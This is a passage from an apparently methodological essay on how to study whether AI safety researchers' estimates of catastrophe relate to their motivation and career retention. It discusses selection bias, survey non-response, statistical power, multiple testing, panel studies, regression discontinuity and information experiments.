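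Munafò and colleagues also found what looks like a case of this in real data from a long-running study of families in south-west England. A mother's genetic tendency to smoke was unrelated to whether she had a degree in the full study, but the two were related in a sub-study of 1,018 mothers and their children, chosen because DNA samples were available from several dates. This was presumably because smoking and education both affected which mothers kept attending.

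Both kinds of filter may have affected a result from MATS. In three cohorts, applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS treats this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight. But people who got in despite poor coding scores presumably had other strengths, which mentors may also have valued, and this could hide a real benefit of coding skill. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed.

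### People who don't reply

In 2024, 46% of MATS alumni replied to a survey, and 78% of those who replied said they were working on alignment. That is 0.46 × 0.78 = 36% of all alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 36% + 54% = 90%, if all of them were, and the survey alone cannot narrow that range.

It is unlikely that all or none of the non-respondents were still in the field. If 60% of them were, the overall share would be 68%, and if 40% were, it would be 57%. Both figures depend on assumptions about the non-respondents.

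The range is even wider for a comparison between groups. If MATS had recorded doom estimates, and people with high and low estimates had replied at the same rate and reported the same 78% retention, true retention in each group could still be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The real gap between the groups could be as large as 54 percentage points in either direction.

Researchers sometimes check for non-response bias by comparing respondents and non-respondents on traits they can look up. AI Impacts did this for its 2023 survey of AI researchers. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher median estimates of extinction risk. These biases partly offset each other, and neither seems large. But researchers can't make this comparison for doom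 estimates, the trait most likely to matter here, because they don't have non-respondents' estimates.

A better solution for retention is to look up alumni's jobs. MATS says that these are usually public knowledge and that it was looking them up separately. If it could trace nine in ten of the non-respondents, the jobs of only about 5% of alumni would remain unknown, and the 54-point range would shrink to about five points. Public profiles don't show how motivated people are, though, or why they left.

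### How many people a study needs

Even a representative sample can be too small to estimate a correlation precisely. To find the 95% confidence interval for a correlation, statisticians convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n - 3). For the Summit's correlation of -0.25 between AGI dates and doom estimates, z is -0.255. With 59 people the standard error is 0.134, so the interval for z runs from -0.517 to 0.007. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is about -0.48 to 0.01, so the true correlation could be quite strong or close to zero.

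A planned study can use the same conversion to work out how many people it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3.

| True correlation | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.25 | 124 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.17 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

*Localizing sensory processing sensitivity and its subdomains within its relevant trait space*, a study of a personality trait, gives the same sample size, 783, for a correlation of 0.1. The table includes a row for 0.17 because that was the median correlation in ten psychology journals, according to *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*. If the link between doom estimates and motivation is about that strong, a study would need about 270 people to detect it, more than any of the surveys of safety researchers had.

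Small samples also exaggerate the correlations they detect. With 59 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.17, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least half. In the same ten journals, the median correlation reported as significant was 0.29.

Range restriction makes small samples a bigger problem because weaker correlations take more people to detect. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 takes about 47 people, but if filtering lowers the correlation to 0.21, it takes about 170.

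Retention is a yes-or-no outcome, so the required sample size is calculated differently. If 80% of very worried fellows and 60% of the others stay in the field, a study needs about 82 people in each group to detect the difference. If a shortage of jobs halves both rates, to 40% and 30%, it needs about 356 in each.

### Many tests on one dataset

Even if nothing in a dataset is related to anything else, about one test in twenty will be significant at the 5% level, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 - 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false positive. A survey that asks about doom estimates, timelines, tractability, hours, burnout and career plans easily allows that many comparisons.

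The standard precaution is to require stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025. For a sample the size of AE Studio's, this would raise the smallest significant correlation from about 0.18 to 0.27, well above the 0.19 that AE Studio found while exploring its data.

MATS's review of its selection process contains 31 separate analyses and makes no overall correction for the number of tests. It relies mainly on whether a result recurs in several cohorts. This is sensible, because if there is no link, the chance of a significant result in the same direction in three independent cohorts is about 1 in 32,000. But it doesn't help with selection bias, since the same filter can produce the same false result every year. Research on doom estimates and careers can't check for recurrence yet, because nobody has collected the data.

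### A peak in the middle

If motivation peaks at moderate doom estimates, a correlation between the two can be badly misleading. Here is an invented sample of 60 people whose estimates are skewed as real ones tend to be.

| Doom estimate | People | Motivation out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 4 |
| 30% | 18 | 7 |
| 50% | 9 | 8 |
| 70% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 |

The correlation between doom estimates and motivation is 0.52, but the three people who put the chance of doom at 90% are no more motivated than the 24 who put it at 10%. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that worry motivates people than it looks.

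Plotting the data or comparing average motivation in each band of doom estimates would reveal the peak if there were enough people in the top bands. Only nine Summit respondents gave 70% or more. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their average motivation and everyone else's would therefore be about 0.7 standard deviations, so only a steep fall in motivation among the most worried would stand out.

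### What came first

The Harvard event shows how easily a single survey can mislead about causal order. Kestin and Soares found no significant link beforehand between people's familiarity with arguments about AI risk and their estimates. About an hour later, the correlation was -0.25, because newcomers had raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average while people who already knew a lot had barely moved. Someone who surveyed the audience only as it left might have concluded that learning about the subject gradually reassures people.

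A workplace can have a similar effect over months. Suppose researchers at one office give an average doom estimate of 40% and work 50 hours a week, because their colleagues talk constantly about the danger and stay late. At another office of the same size, the averages are 15% and 42 hours. Within each office, estimates and hours are unrelated, with standard deviations of 20 percentage points and 8 hours. Pooling the two offices would produce a correlation of about 0.24 between estimates and hours. Comparing people within the same office would remove it, but most published surveys are too small for that.

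A single event can change both people's doom estimates and how hard they work. After an alarming incident involving an AI system, people who follow the news closely might raise their estimates and work longer hours, perhaps because their employer has more to do. People who missed the news might change neither. Estimates and effort would then rise together in the same people, even if the estimates had no effect on effort.

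Motivation may also affect the doom estimate. A researcher worn out by a failed project may start to see the whole problem as hopeless, and one who has just had a good result may feel that the odds have improved. In a single-date survey, either case would look like evidence that pessimism lowers motivation.

### Following people after they leave

A panel survey that kept following people after they left would solve several of these problems. Researchers would ask new entrants for their doom estimates, perceived tractability and hours, and repeat the questions every year. They could then check whether, among people who started out equally motivated, those with high estimates in one year were more likely to have left by the next. They could also check whether motivation fell before the estimate rose.

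Such a panel needn't be very expensive. If it lost 10% of its members a year, it would have to start with about 330 people to have 194 left after five years. AI Impacts describes paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each. At that rate, six annual rounds would cost about $77,000 in payments, plus staff time to find people and keep their answers confidential. The main drawback is the wait, because a panel that started now would not have five years of data until late 2031.

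The main weakness of a panel is that the people who drop out are rarely a random subset. In the English family study, Munafò and colleagues found that heavier smokers and mothers with a higher body mass index were less likely to keep taking part. Disillusioned safety researchers may also drop out, which would bring back the bias the panel was meant to remove. Munafò and colleagues note that analysts can adjust for drop-out if they know what drives it, and the estimates and motivation recorded in earlier years would help with this. Public job records could show whether those who dropped out had left the field. But a panel can't rule out that some event changed both estimates and motivation between two rounds.

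### Asking before anyone is selected

If programmes asked for doom estimates on their application forms, they could later trace every applicant, including those they rejected. A large fellowship has enough applicants for such a study to detect a correlation as small as 0.1. Looking up 2,200 people at ten minutes each would take about 370 hours, roughly nine weeks of full-time work.

Some outcomes, such as mentors' ratings, exist only for the people a programme admits. Pfaffel and colleagues treat the outcomes of rejected applicants as missing data. They use the admitted group to model how the outcome depends on the information in the applications, then fill in plausible outcomes for the rejected applicants. They repeat this many times, analyse each completed dataset and average the results. In their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, this method was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas.

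The method assumes that selection depended only on information in the dataset. If mentors also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, the filled-in outcomes could be wrong. The method is also less accurate when a programme admits a small share of applicants, and MATS admits about 5%.

Applicants may not give honest estimates. MATS already scores how applicants rank AI risks, so they might not believe a promise to keep their estimates from selectors. Surveying applicants also misses people who never apply, including any who think the problem is hopeless. The estimates could also predict entry without causing it.

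### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Where a programme admits everyone above a certain score, applicants just above the line should closely resemble those just below it, so comparing their later outcomes shows the effect of admission. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) traces it to a 1960 study of students who received a certificate for test scores above a threshold. The key assumption is that people's other characteristics don't change abruptly at the line. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) adds that people must not be able to control precisely which side they fall on.

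Wang and colleagues used this design to study grants. Reviewers set the scores, so applicants couldn't place themselves just above the line, and applicants just above and just below it looked alike on all ten characteristics the team checked. Because the score did not entirely decide who got the money, they used the side of the line a person fell on to predict funding, then used that predicted funding to explain the person's later career. A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good over the next ten years.

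The design could show whether working in AI safety changes people's doom estimates. A programme would ask applicants above and below its admission cut-off for their estimates two years later, and a persistent gap between the groups would suggest that getting in had an effect. The design can't directly show how a high estimate affects a career, because no cut-off determines people's estimates. But if the application form had recorded estimates, researchers could see whether, among people who narrowly missed a place, the more worried were more likely to keep trying.

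A suitable cut-off is hard to find. For summer 2026, MATS advanced roughly the top 600 applicants on its combined score to the final stage. But mentors almost never ranked people near the bottom of that group, so narrowly reaching the final stage hardly changed an applicant's chance of a place. The line between offers and the waiting list would be better, but that cohort had about 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. Comparing those 63 with a similar number who narrowly got in could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 24 percentage points in later employment. Mentors also decided the order themselves, and might have drawn the line where they saw a real drop in quality.

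Wang and colleagues studied 1,184 applicants who scored close to the cutoff, drawn from 15 years of applications. MATS would have to combine many cohorts to get near that number, and the result would apply only to borderline applicants, who may respond to rejection differently from those who were never close.

### Randomising information

The most direct test would be to change some people's doom estimates at random and then follow their careers. Researchers can't directly assign beliefs, but they can give a random half of a group accurate information that tends to shift them. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews how economists do this, including how to measure beliefs and how to deal with people who give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, lists precautions against such answers, such as waiting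 before the follow-up survey or having a different organisation run it for an apparently unrelated reason.

The reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had about 22 people per passage, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.84 standard deviations between two passages. A few minutes' reading would probably have a much smaller effect.

An experiment on careers would need thousands of participants. Suppose the information raises doom estimates by an average of ten percentage points, and this increases the share of people who enter the field within two years from 10% to 12%. Detecting that change would take about 3,840 people in each group, or 7,680 altogether, more than three times the number who applied to MATS for summer 2026. Paying them $50 each would cost about $380,000, before any other expenses. Measuring career intentions instead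 would probably take fewer people, but many of them would not act on their intentions.

Information also tends to change more than one belief. At Harvard, the audience became more worried and more confident in its estimates, with average confidence rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. A vivid account of the danger might also shorten people's timelines or convince them that nothing can be done. If more or fewer of them then entered the field, the experiment would show that the information had an effect, but not which belief caused it.

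It would help to separate doom estimates from perceived tractability if another group were told what safety work has achieved, rather than how large the risk is. This would require another 3,840 people if the information had an equally small effect on entry, and some of them would probably also conclude from it that the risk was lower.
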